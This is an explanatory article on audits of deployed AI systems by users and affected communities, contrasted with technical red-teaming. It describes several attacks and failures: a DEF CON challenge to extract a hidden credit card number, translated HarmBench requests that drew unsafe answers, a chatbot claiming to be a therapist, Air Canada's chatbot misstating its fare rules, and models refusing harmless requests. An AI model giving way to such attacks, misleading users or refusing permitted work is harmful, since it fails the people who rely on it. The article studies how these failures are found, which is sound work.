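# Audits of deployed AI systems by users and affected communities

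## What user-led and community-led audits are, and who runs them

People who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions can examine it for failures that its makers missed. Researchers call this an audit, a term they borrowed from tests for racial discrimination in housing. Some people work alone, using their own accounts, while others work through a disability association, a drivers' organisation or a university project.

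A case from LinkedIn shows the simplest form of audit. In autumn 2025, several women who suspected that the site's ranking algorithm favoured men changed the name, photograph or gender setting on their profiles and watched how their audience changed. Hinchliffe (2025) collected some of the results in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*. Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours, and her impressions rose 818% compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting, and her reach rose 220%. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which Cooper attributed to now appearing on the site as a Black man. Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that the company's systems do not use gender, race or age to decide who sees a post, and that side-by-side snapshots are not a reliable measure.

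Jain had a point about the snapshots, because comparing one week with the next mixes the effect of gender with the effects of topic, timing and luck. The entrepreneur Cindy Gallop had come closer to an experiment that summer. Business Report (2025) recounts that she recruited friends, including men with far fewer followers, to publish the same post. Gallop's copy reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers, while the two men each got several thousand impressions. The text was the same, but the accounts differed. Neither test could rule out the explanation that Hinchliffe found likely, which was that LinkedIn ranks posts by things like position and network, and men start ahead on both. If so, Jain's statement is true and women still reach fewer readers. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was correct.

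### What counts as an audit, and what outsiders can see

An audit examines a system's behaviour or effects in an organised way to investigate a stated concern, and produces evidence that others can check. A deployed system is one already in use and affecting real people. The operator is the organisation that builds, sells or runs the system.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit more strictly, as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards fixed in advance. The LinkedIn tests would not meet this definition, because the women had no agreed standard to test against and had a personal stake in the answer. The looser sense comes from social science. Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues describe an auditor as someone who repeatedly queries an algorithm, records the results, and infers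 from them how it works and what effects it may have. The repetition matters because a single odd result can have many causes. Metaxa told Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, that auditors do this without direct access to the system's internals. Audits by users and communities are audits in this looser sense.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons, which still hold, why auditors can't simply read the code. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing them would also help spammers. Even Reddit, a discussion site that opened most of its code, kept one part of its voting system secret for this reason. Published code can also be hard to interpret. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what Reddit's ranking code did, and they made headway by feeding data into it and looking at the results. Discrimination is rarely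 found in a single line of code. It can arise from the combination of an algorithm with a particular body of data, so an auditor with the code but no data might never see it. The case against relying on code is stronger for today's language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from rules that a person wrote.

Outsiders therefore work with a system's inputs and outputs, and usually with only a small share of those. Many systems tailor their results to each person, so each user sees only their own. This is the practical reason these audits tend to become collective.

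### From housing tests to users' own audits

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to measure racial discrimination by landlords. In a well-known later version, researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and counted the replies. Because they assigned the names at random, a difference in replies is evidence that the name caused it.

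Sandvig and colleagues proposed turning this method on internet platforms. The transfer changed the politics of the exercise. A housing audit estimated discrimination across a whole market, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of a search engine is in effect an audit of Google, which had up to 98% of the market in some countries, so auditors could expect organised opposition from a powerful company. The paper set out five designs:

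- reading the code;
- asking users about their experience;
- sending automated queries;
- creating fake accounts, known as sock puppets;
- recruiting many human testers.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising design, partly because a program that poses as a user might break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person paid to do the same thing probably would not. The US Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, but operators' terms of service still commonly forbid automated data collection.

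Researchers remained in charge in all five designs. The paper also mentioned one precursor that users ran themselves, BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of name-your-own-price travel services pooled their experience to work out how best to bid.

Seven years later, Shen, DeVos and colleagues focused on such people in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). They defined everyday auditing as users detecting, understanding or interrogating a system's harmful behaviour in the course of ordinary use. They contrasted this with crowdwork, in which hired workers complete fragments of a task that someone else designed, often without knowing its overall aim. Everyday auditors decide for themselves how to proceed, often together. Shen and colleagues gathered 15 cases, from image search to credit cards, and described the stages of such efforts. To show why experts need users' help, they described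 a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The researchers started from prominent examples they already knew and searched the news for more, so the 15 cases are a sample of successes. They show that users can find what experts miss, but not how often this happens.

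Examining a whole system can still mean labelling thousands of outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work. A participant labels a small number of online comments as toxic or harmless. The software then predicts how that person would label the rest, using the many individual judgements in the system's own training data, and highlights topics where the person and the system disagree. The participant investigates these and writes a report. Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel on a popular model for detecting toxic comments. They reproduced problems that formal audits had already found and raised less familiar ones. The model missed veiled forms of hate, and it flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which presents a system for communities to evaluate language models,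 credits this work with recasting auditing from an expert service to something a community can do.

### Four questions that separate the kinds

Participation in an audit can take very different forms. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a spectrum from audits in which the organiser closely directs the testers to audits in which users take the initiative. Four questions help to place an audit on this spectrum.

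| | User-led audit | Community-led audit | User-engaged audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it? | People who use the system | A group with a shared language, disability, job, place or experience, or an auditor who approaches the group | An operator or researcher |
| Who chooses the question? | The users | The group | The organiser |
| Who judges harm? | The users | The group | Participants report, and the organiser decides what counts |
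| Who owns the findings? | The users | The group, often jointly with a technical partner | The organiser |

User-led and community-led audits overlap, and the LinkedIn tests had elements of both. The distinction matters when the people affected are not the users. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, gives the example of software that screens CVs. The user is a personnel officer, but the people the software may harm are applicants from ethnic minorities, who never use it.

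Who starts an audit matters least of the four, since a group may adopt an outsider's idea as its own. The choice of question matters a great deal. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, those patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor asked only to check the accuracy of the cost predictions could have passed the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who sets a system's goals, who controls the tools, who gains and who can contest the results. Their test examines the power around a system,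 but it reflects the same worry that whoever frames the question largely determines the answer.

Whoever owns an audit decides whether to publish it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (Magaard, 2026) draws on two completed national audits that remain unreleased, one of a model that scores child-welfare risk and one of an algorithm that matches people to jobs through a public employment service.

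### Borderline cases

The software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained online that Apple's credit card gave him a limit 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns, and his complaint spread. Shen and colleagues count this as everyday auditing, because they include any action by which users notice, question or draw attention to harmful behaviour by a system. Under the definition given earlier, the complaint is a lead, and it becomes an audit when somebody organises a check that others can follow. One person can run such a check. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, audited Google's advertising by herself after she saw an advertisement that linked her own name with an arrest record. A single example can also be useful evidence. When the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled his Black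 friends as "gorillas", one screenshot proved that the failure could occur, but it could not establish prevalence, meaning the share of all uses or users that a failure affects.

When a company pays a panel of users to audit its system, the audit is user-engaged rather than user-led, because the company selects the panel, sets the tasks and keeps the reports. Payment does not determine who leads an audit, so a community that receives a fee can still lead its own if it keeps control of the question and the findings.

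Workshops designed by researchers are harder to classify. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers ran sessions in which educators in Hawai'i helped to design auditing tools. The local setting shaped which outputs the educators found concerning and which tools they wanted, so they had a real say in judging harm. But the researchers convened the sessions and chose tool design as the subject, which makes the project user-engaged rather than user-led. The IndieLabel study was slightly closer to user-led. Lam and colleagues chose the toxicity model, but the participants pursued their own hypotheses about it and wrote their own reports.

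If a government runs a public contest to find faults in a chatbot, but officials write the tasks, score the entries and decide what to release, the participants control no more than a company's panel does. Such a contest may well still have the advantage of being independent of the operator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes framework authority, which covers what counts as harm and how to score it, from content authority, which covers the supply of tasks, data or languages within someone else's framework. The paper finds this split even between governments. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, while Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated test data in Kiswahili. No record shows Kenya running the models.

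These contests often use the format of red-teaming, in which assigned testers or software deliberately try to make a system produce unwanted behaviour. Public red-teaming recruits members of the public to do this, usually in a timed event with set tasks.

### Who runs these audits

Individual users have the fewest resources: their own account, their spare time and what they know from daily use. Sweeney and Joy Buolamwini were already experts when they became affected users. Buolamwini began testing commercial face-analysis products after one failed to detect her face. Most of the small business owners who investigated the review site Yelp had no expert training.

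Disability and language groups can reach people whom an outside auditor would struggle to find, and their members recognise failures that others would miss. They tend to lack technical staff, however. According to Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, even experienced organisers are often unfamiliar with the specifics of AI, so they find it hard to describe problems in terms an operator must answer. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, groups that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. Free credits for a company's models are less secure than a grant, because the company can withdraw them at any time, while a grant stays with the group for the funded period.

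Workers' groups have a direct financial interest and, in some cases, lawyers. In September, Booth (2026) reported in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* on a lawsuit alleging that Uber's pay-setting system broke privacy law and pushed down earnings. Worker Info Exchange International, the organisation behind a Dutch collective action over the same pay system, describes itself in *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* as a non-profit of data experts, drivers, lawyers and researchers. It alleges that Uber's commission has in some cases taken more than half the fare. This claim comes from a party to a lawsuit, but records from many drivers could test it, whereas one driver's records would prove little.

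Civil-society organizations supply much of the technical help that the other groups need. The Eticas Foundation, based in Spain, has worked in applied AI ethics since 2012. In its community-led audits, it relies on a local partner that knows the people affected. It has only the access that the law and its partners can provide.

Newsrooms bring publicity and reporting skill to audits, and they can move quickly. During the LinkedIn affair, a reporter at the news agency AFP switched her own settings to male. According to the story carried by Mathrubhumi, several of her posts then gained thousands more impressions than in the week before. Her test had the same weakness as the users' tests. Reporters have also done more systematic work. *The Atlantic* queried Netflix's web addresses one by one and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film, and ProPublica audited an algorithm that US courts used to predict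 reoffending.

University teams have research methods, grants and the time to build tools. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a workflow that guides users through an audit of generative AI and passes their findings to the people who build it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that gives the human auditor four AI assistants. One proposes prompts to try, another points out possible failures in the answers, a third drafts the report, and a fourth combines the findings of many sessions for the operator's staff. Several members of that team work at eBay or Microsoft, and such industry ties are common in this line of research. They make it more likely that someone in industry will read the results, but they also mean that the tools tend to send findings only to the operator.

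Only governments can compel disclosure or audits. In 1984 a US regulator ordered operators of airline reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked, after American Airlines had used its system to favour its own flights. New York City now requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Governments can also fund their own testing institutes, but they depend on others to learn how a failure feels to the person it affects.

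Operators of AI systems hold the code, the logs and the budget for an audit, but they are not independent. Several have invited users to take part. In 2021 Twitter ran a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for demonstrating unfair behaviour, on its image-cropping algorithm, and Google, Meta and OpenAI have run schemes of their own. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had tried to involve users in auditing. The practitioners wanted users' help to overcome their teams' blind spots and to gather evidence for fairness work inside the company. They had trouble recruiting people with the relevant experience, and their colleagues worried about publicity, privacy and legal exposure.

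These resources are very unevenly spread across the world. Magaard counts fewer than twenty published audits of deployed systems by outside auditors across the Global South in a decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. She attributes this more to a lack of money than to a lack of skill, since expertise grows where somebody pays for it and nobody is currently required to pay. Her count includes only published professional audits, so it will have missed informal efforts by users, but the gap is too wide for those to close.

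### Auditing without the operator's cooperation

Most of these groups must work without the operator's help. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) is the fullest practical account of how to do so. In the guide, an "adversarial" audit is done by a third party with restricted access, while in an "internal" audit independent auditors work with the developers and receive their data. An adversarial audit has to wait until after deployment, because the auditor can study only effects that have begun to show, so it cannot prevent the harm people suffer in the meantime.

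The first task is to find a way in. Eticas suggests four checks:

- Can the auditor reach any part of the system, for instance through a public website?
- Does any open or public record describe it?
- Can the auditor talk to the people affected?
- Can anyone observe its inputs or outputs, even indirectly?

An audit can go ahead if one organisation agrees to help. When Eticas examined VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, it could not obtain the database of cases. It instead used a public record of homicide victims and reached women who had suffered such violence through the Ana Bella Foundation, a civil-society organisation. The homicide record can help identify women whose danger the tool underrated, but it leaves out all the cases that did not end in death.

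The auditor then studies the setting in which the system operates, maps the parties involved, and checks what data the law and the operator's terms of service allow. Next, the auditor forms alliances with affected groups before settling on a method, then collects and analyses the data and makes recommendations. Eticas treats this order as a guide and expects auditors to change it. It also urges them to look for groups that earlier research has overlooked. Before its own audit of facial recognition in insurance, studies had found such software biased against women and people of colour, but nobody had tested it on people whose disabilities show in their facial features.

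Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank audit methods by how much they involve the community. Experiments that members help to design and then carry out as real users rank highest. Collecting records from members' ordinary use comes second. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation supports this method by entitling people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds on them, a right that the auditor cannot exercise for them. Interviews and observation come third, followed by comparing a system's predictions with real outcomes. The community mostly advises and watches when auditors use sock puppets, automated queries or code review.

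Three of the foundation's audits illustrate what communities contribute. For the audit of RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, the prisoners' rights group Iridia identified whom to interview, built trust and conducted interviews. The audit found that prisoners were the least aware that the system existed, and that prison staff did not feel able to contradict its estimates. For the audit of Azul, a Zurich Insurance system that prices life cover from a scan of the client's face, the Down syndrome association Cedown Jerez recruited participants who donated their data. For a study of ride-hailing prices in Roma neighbourhoods, Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which works with Roma communities, supplied a better map of settlements than any available from official sources.

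Eticas calls all three audits community-led, though it grants that the degree of participation varied. Judged by the four questions, the label looks generous. Iridia helped shape the method, but the prisoners themselves were interviewees, and Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe Cedown Jerez's role as bringing in people who trusted it. None of these audits could have gone ahead without the partner, which gives a community some leverage over the auditor even where it did not set the question. The community has much less leverage over the system's operator. Eticas acknowledges that an outside audit cannot conclusively assess a whole system, but it can identify instances of bias or error, put pressure on the developer to address them, and help regulators ask better questions.

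## How these audits differ from technical red-teaming

An outside auditor is rarely the first person to look for a system's failures. Most companies that build generative AI run some form of red-teaming first, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to disclose how they red-teamed them. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to Cold War military simulations in which a red team played the enemy. Cybersecurity professionals adopted it for simulated break-ins, and AI developers took it from them. Red-teamers, like auditing users, look for what a system's makers missed, so an operator might reasonably ask what an audit would add.

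Technical red-teaming tests the AI system itself. It is narrower than the older tradition, in which red-teamers examine a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, but it is now more common. Most of the work in a typical exercise is writing prompts to a model, or having another model write them, and then analysing the answers. Some security professionals think this can hardly be called red-teaming. Will Pearce, a cybersecurity practitioner, told Singh and colleagues that much of it is scanning for normal faults, which companies should have done before release anyway, whereas a red team is meant to find problems nobody has considered.

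### Six points of difference

| | Technical red-teaming | User-led or community-led audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the hypotheses | A list of risks, usually the operator's | Trouble that people have met in using the system or living with its decisions |
| Kind of use | Hostile or extreme | Ordinary |
| Who judges harm | The operator, usually by its own written policy | The people affected |
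| Timing | Mostly before release | After release |
| Access | Whatever the operator grants, sometimes including unreleased versions | What any user can see, plus records that members can obtain |
| Product | A list of inputs that made the system fail | An account of effects on people |

The first row matters most because the hypotheses limit everything that follows. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, describes how teams use risk taxonomies and threat models to decide which harms to look for, which groups of users to consider and which scenarios to try first, often with too little guidance or research on users. A threat model sets out what could go wrong, who might cause it and under what conditions. The women who tested LinkedIn had no such document and started from something odd they had noticed about their own audiences.

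The rows describe tendencies, and most have exceptions. When the AI company Anthropic hired crowdworkers to red-team a model in 2022, it told them to judge for themselves what was harmful. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that fixed instructions erase a worker's own values, which defeats the purpose of recruiting people with different values. On timing, most of the practitioners they interviewed thought red-teaming worked best just before release, once other checks were complete, but some also saw a use for it after release. An AI safety specialist said her team red-teamed only major releases, because a full exercise for every small change would be too slow and expensive.

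Red-teamers usually have better access than users. An operator can let them try an unreleased version, or one with its safeguards reduced, but will usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Contract testers told Singh and colleagues that they often chose not to raise a safety problem with the company that hired them, because doing so might have stopped them from writing about it publicly later. Users who audit a system from outside see much less of it but can publish their findings, subject to the operator's terms of service and the law.

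### Testers find what they expect

The argument that red-teaming misses harm to communities rests on the premises that testers find what their background prepares them to expect, that a test built from a specification rarely finds what the specification omits, and that ordinary use differs from attack. Each premise has some evidence, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-known study of testers' backgrounds is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). It noted that in earlier exercises most red-teamers identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women. The researchers recruited a more even mix of 225 people, who held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model in January 2024. Software assembled each tester's instructions from a safety rule, a type of use and other settings. If the rule concerned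 hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both.

Two people from the targeted group then rated whether the model had broken the rule, and explained why. If they disagreed sharply, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields, and Weidinger and colleagues treated experience of prejudice as the same kind of expertise. For comparison, they also had outsiders rate some of the conversations about stereotypes and hate speech. Only group members rated 59% of the conversations on those topics, only outsiders rated 24%, and both rated 17%. Group members' ratings were more sensitive than outsiders'.

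This only partly supports the premise. The gain was in recognising harm in a finished conversation, which is a different skill from knowing where to look for it. More sensitive ratings are also not necessarily more accurate, although the people an ethnic stereotype describes are probably best placed to judge it. The study also kept the operator's rules, so raters from the targeted group could report that the model had broken a rule but could not add one.

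In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Outsiders easily overlook this prejudice because it looks like a fair judgement of merit. The participants used their experience of discrimination to work out where a language model's bias was likely to show. The work caused stress and led some to think worse of their own group, but participants also felt a greater sense of agency. The researchers had anticipated distress and screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Since all 20 participants belonged to the stigmatised group, the study cannot show how much outsiders would have missed.

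At a public red-teaming event, a student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got a vague answer that could have described anywhere. Few professional testers would have known enough about the town to notice.

### A test rarely goes beyond its specification

Several recent studies have found that automated red-teaming discovers more vulnerabilities than human testers do, at lower cost. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts this but points out that these studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a predetermined list of harms. Software can search that list better than people can, but it cannot detect when a harm is missing from it.

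Gaikwad's precedents come from older fields, where tests were sound for the people and faults they covered but missed problems outside that range. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson examined fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation or human procedure, which the cryptographers had not been studying. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. In 2020, decades after the devices came into use, Sjoding and colleagues reported that the oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

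Red-teamers describe the same problem. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a list of known risks helps testers get started, but that testers tend to rely on the list and report problems in the categories they were given, even when an organiser encourages them to look beyond it.

Gaikwad tested whether a gap remained in practice by giving a small model that Meta released in 2024 requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language safety benchmark, in English and in translation. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the requests and judged the answers, so some of the 35 may be errors. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one model.

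The experiment supports a narrower claim than Gaikwad's. The translated requests came from the benchmark's own list of harms, so they show what happens when testers leave out a language, but they don't directly test kinds of harm that the list omits. Once a person had thought to add the languages, automation found the failures easily, and the whole test ran on a laptop in about two hours. This fits Gaikwad's view that outsiders should widen the list and software should then search it.

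An operator could object that it patches omissions once it learns of them after release, and Gaikwad grants that this works to a degree. The unsafe rate of about 9% was far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 in 2023, though the two tests used different models. But patching depends on reports reaching the operator, and public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. The objection would hold if reports arrived equally fast in every language. Gaikwad also says the thesis would fail if software confined to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. Nobody appears to have run that comparison yet.

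### Ordinary use is not a mild form of attack

A responsible-AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Red-teamers try to make a system fail, while most users are trying to get something done. An expert in auditing algorithms told Singh's team that a tester can try as many things as possible before release without carrying out daily activities, so the results do not show which failures people will encounter or how often.

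The best numbers on how user flags differ from red-teaming come from *STAR*, in which Weidinger and colleagues sorted nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 topics. The red-team conversations came from their own study, Anthropic's crowdworkers and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The rest were real conversations in which a user had flagged a model's response as undesirable. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations and less than 1% of the red-team conversations. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the conversations with Anthropic's crowdworkers but 0.4% of the flagged ones.

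A flag shows that a user was dissatisfied, not necessarily harmed, and people who flag responses may differ from those who don't. Topics are also only a rough guide to failures. Even so, the gap is very large, and testers who hardly ever asked for advice probably did not find most of the problems that arise when people ask for it.

A Canadian case shows how serious such failures can be. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot a normal question about bereavement fares. The chatbot gave a polite, plausible answer that he could apply for the reduced fare afterwards, which the airline's rules did not allow. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

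A system can also fail ordinary users by refusing harmless requests. Some developers measure how often a model does this, along with how often it breaks their safety policy. But Singh and colleagues warn against assuming that either rate will be the same in normal use as it is on red-team data.

The first two premises of this argument also apply to audits. Users, too, find what their experience prepares them for, and an audit by one community may miss what happens to another. Red-teaming organisers can partly correct for both problems by recruiting more widely and giving looser instructions. The difference between attack and ordinary use is harder to remove, though some organisers have tried. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which opened in July 2023, members of the public looked for innocent-seeming requests that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. The argument is therefore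 a good reason not to rely on red-teaming alone, but it does not show that red-teamers can't find harm to communities.

### Where red-teaming is the better method

Red-teaming is much better suited than user audits to finding some failures. CSET points to attacks that steal a model, corrupt its training data, or use it to extract private information. Ordinary users would rarely notice these attacks, and finding them takes security skills and often access that an operator would be unwise to give to everyone. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, conclude that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. People would agree that a system has failed if it reveals somebody's credit card number, but they may not agree on whether a system is fair, because they disagree about what fairness requires.

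Specialists are also better placed than users to test for dangerous capabilities. In 2023, researchers at the RAND Corporation ran exercises to find out whether language models would increase the risk of large-scale biological attacks beyond that posed by information already on the internet. A community can't wait for an attack to find out, and it would be reckless to ask the general public to investigate.

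Finding faults before release can also be crucial. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw a dangerous capability it discovers later. Even if the operator can still change a system after release, finding a fault earlier allows the operator to fix it before it harms anyone.

Red-teamers with inside access can sometimes trace a failure to its cause. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used one language model to generate test questions for another. When the tested model repeated an offensive joke, they found that the joke appeared hundreds of times in the training data and recommended removing it. An outside auditor could have shown that the model repeated the joke, but could only have guessed why.

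Neither these audits nor technical red-teaming can show that a system is safe. One practitioner compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, in which a positive result probably means you have the problem but a negative result is weak evidence that you don't.

### Public red-teaming and who sets the tasks

Public red-teaming blurs the distinction because the testers may also be users of the system. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, presents public red-teaming as a complement to expert testing. Events so far have varied considerably in how much control participants had.

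The most famous public red-teaming event took place at DEF CON in August 2023. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran it with White House support. More than 2,200 people tested eight language models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 50-minute slots. Friedler and colleagues report that the judges accepted about half of all submissions. One challenge, to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which over 1,000 were successful.

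Participants chose how to approach the 21 challenges, but the organisers had written them beforehand and grouped them under the principles of a White House document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Friedler and colleagues say this ruled out discovering "unknown unknowns", meaning failures that nobody had thought to look for. The challenges, which included a task about credit cards, seem to have shaped what participants talked about. In the sample that Weidinger and colleagues sorted by topic, about a quarter of the DEF CON conversations concerned passwords, personal information or financial data, compared with 3% of the conversations that real users had flagged.

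The fixed list had advantages. It let newcomers start quickly, gave judges a common standard, and made sure somebody tested each risk the organisers cared about. With an open invitation, participants might have found stranger failures but left some known ones untested.

A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Humane Intelligence organised the red-teaming, which took place online in September and October 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an exercise open to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to produce as many violations as possible from three language models in three scenarios:

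- a meal planner that should not give harmful advice about food;
- a travel adviser that should not make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips;
- a film and television guide that should not reveal spoilers.

The ARIA team defined all three scenarios. The tasks were closer to daily life than most of those at DEF CON, and ordinary users do encounter errors such as a wrong travel plan. But the participants were trying to cause the errors. A traveller who needs step-free access would ask whether a hotel has it, but nothing in the scenarios made participants likely to ask that.

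Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for the organisers, intended public exercises to answer a common criticism of in-house red-teaming, that it favours the developer's categories of harm over those users might propose. In the ARIA pilot, a government body chose the tasks instead of a developer, but users still had no say. The follow-up gave participants slightly more influence. The organisers selected testers from the 30 highest scorers and asked them to test office software against six categories of risk and to assess how useful the categories were. Selecting by score favours people who are good at provoking violations, and they may not be the people most likely to be harmed by them. Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's government on a multilingual exercise covering nine countries.

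By the test of who chooses the question, DEF CON and the ARIA pilot were user-engaged exercises rather than audits led by users.

### What the public's feedback is for

The fullest study of public events comes from Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. They also observed DEF CON and two events in early 2024. In January, election officials and other experts assessed five language models' answers about elections. In February, participants at a gathering in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, did red-teaming and tried out uses of AI in Black life.

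The researchers found their interviewees through their own networks and referrals, and the Alliance had helped run the DEF CON event, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is. People disagreed about what these events were for. A community college student at DEF CON valued the open evaluation but worried that the companies were harvesting participants' data while only pretending to listen. A participant in Tulsa thought the event moved too fast for beginners. Both organisers and participants valued the events as education, whatever they contributed to safety. Singh and colleagues see an imbalance of power in the usual format, because the public can test finished systems but has no part in shaping them during development.

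Distinguishing two kinds of public feedback helps explain these disagreements. In instrumental feedback, the organiser turns people's concerns into data, measurements or rules that developers can use to improve a system. In deliberative feedback, people take part in public oversight by discussing what a system does to them, what its priorities should be and how to hold its operator to account. Adversarial Nibbler was mainly instrumental, Greenwood was mainly deliberative, and DEF CON had elements of both.

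A developer can act immediately on instrumental feedback, such as a set of failed prompts, while a discussion may produce no clear instruction. However, instrumental feedback leaves out any objection that does not fit the required format. At DEF CON, participants could show that a model would claim to be a licensed therapist, but the challenges gave them no way to argue that a company should not sell a chatbot to lonely people in the first place. Audits by users can have the same limitation. A community that hands over a list of errors and has no say in what happens next has given instrumental feedback, even if it chose every question itself.

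### An invented example: the benefits-office chatbot

Suppose a city's benefits office plans to launch a chatbot that answers questions about housing support and helps people apply. Before the launch, the office hires a red team and gives it access to a test version. The team checks whether an outsider can obtain other claimants' records, change someone's application or make the chatbot produce abuse. It finds that the chatbot sometimes discloses details from another person's file. The office fixes the fault before any claimant uses the system, which would have been impossible with an audit after release.

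The red team also checks the chatbot's advice against 200 sample cases supplied by the office. The advice is correct in every case, but all the cases describe people with a steady monthly wage. The rules say that applicants with irregular hours should give their average earnings over three months, and the chatbot asks everyone for last month's pay. Someone who has just had an unusually good month is wrongly told that they don't qualify, and gives up. The answer is polite and breaks no safety rule, so the red team has no reason to examine it further.

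A few months after the launch, members of a local claimants' group compare their experiences and notice that several cleaners and delivery drivers got the same answer from the chatbot. Thirty members then save their conversations, and a welfare adviser checks each answer against the rules. The adviser concludes that the chatbot wrongly turned away six people, and the group records what happened to them, including one who fell behind with the rent.

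This audit has gaps too. The members can't tell how many people across the city got the same wrong answer, because thirty volunteers from one group are not a fair sample of claimants. They haven't heard from people who couldn't open the chatbot. They would almost certainly have missed the leak of personal data, and they found the earnings problem only after it had cost people money.

The office might instead hold a public red-teaming day and invite claimants. If one of the tasks were to make the chatbot misstate the rules on earnings, somebody would probably find the fault within the hour. But someone would first have to think of that task, and the cleaners and drivers are the most likely to do so. If the office let them write the tasks and judge the answers, the day would be close to a community-led audit.

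Once the group has reported the fault, the red team can add irregular earnings to its sample cases and use software to test thousands of variations before the next version goes live. The group may also ask that anyone the chatbot turns away be able to speak to a member of staff. More sample cases would not have produced this request, which the office would have to decide on as a matter of policy.

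## How ordinary users find and investigate failures

The women who tested LinkedIn began with a suspicion, told other people, changed their profiles to see what would happen, and asked the company to explain. Shen and colleagues found a similar sequence in the cases they studied most closely and divide it into four stages: noticing a problem, raising awareness of it, forming and testing hypotheses, and seeking a remedy. Users may repeat stages, reorder them, or give up partway.

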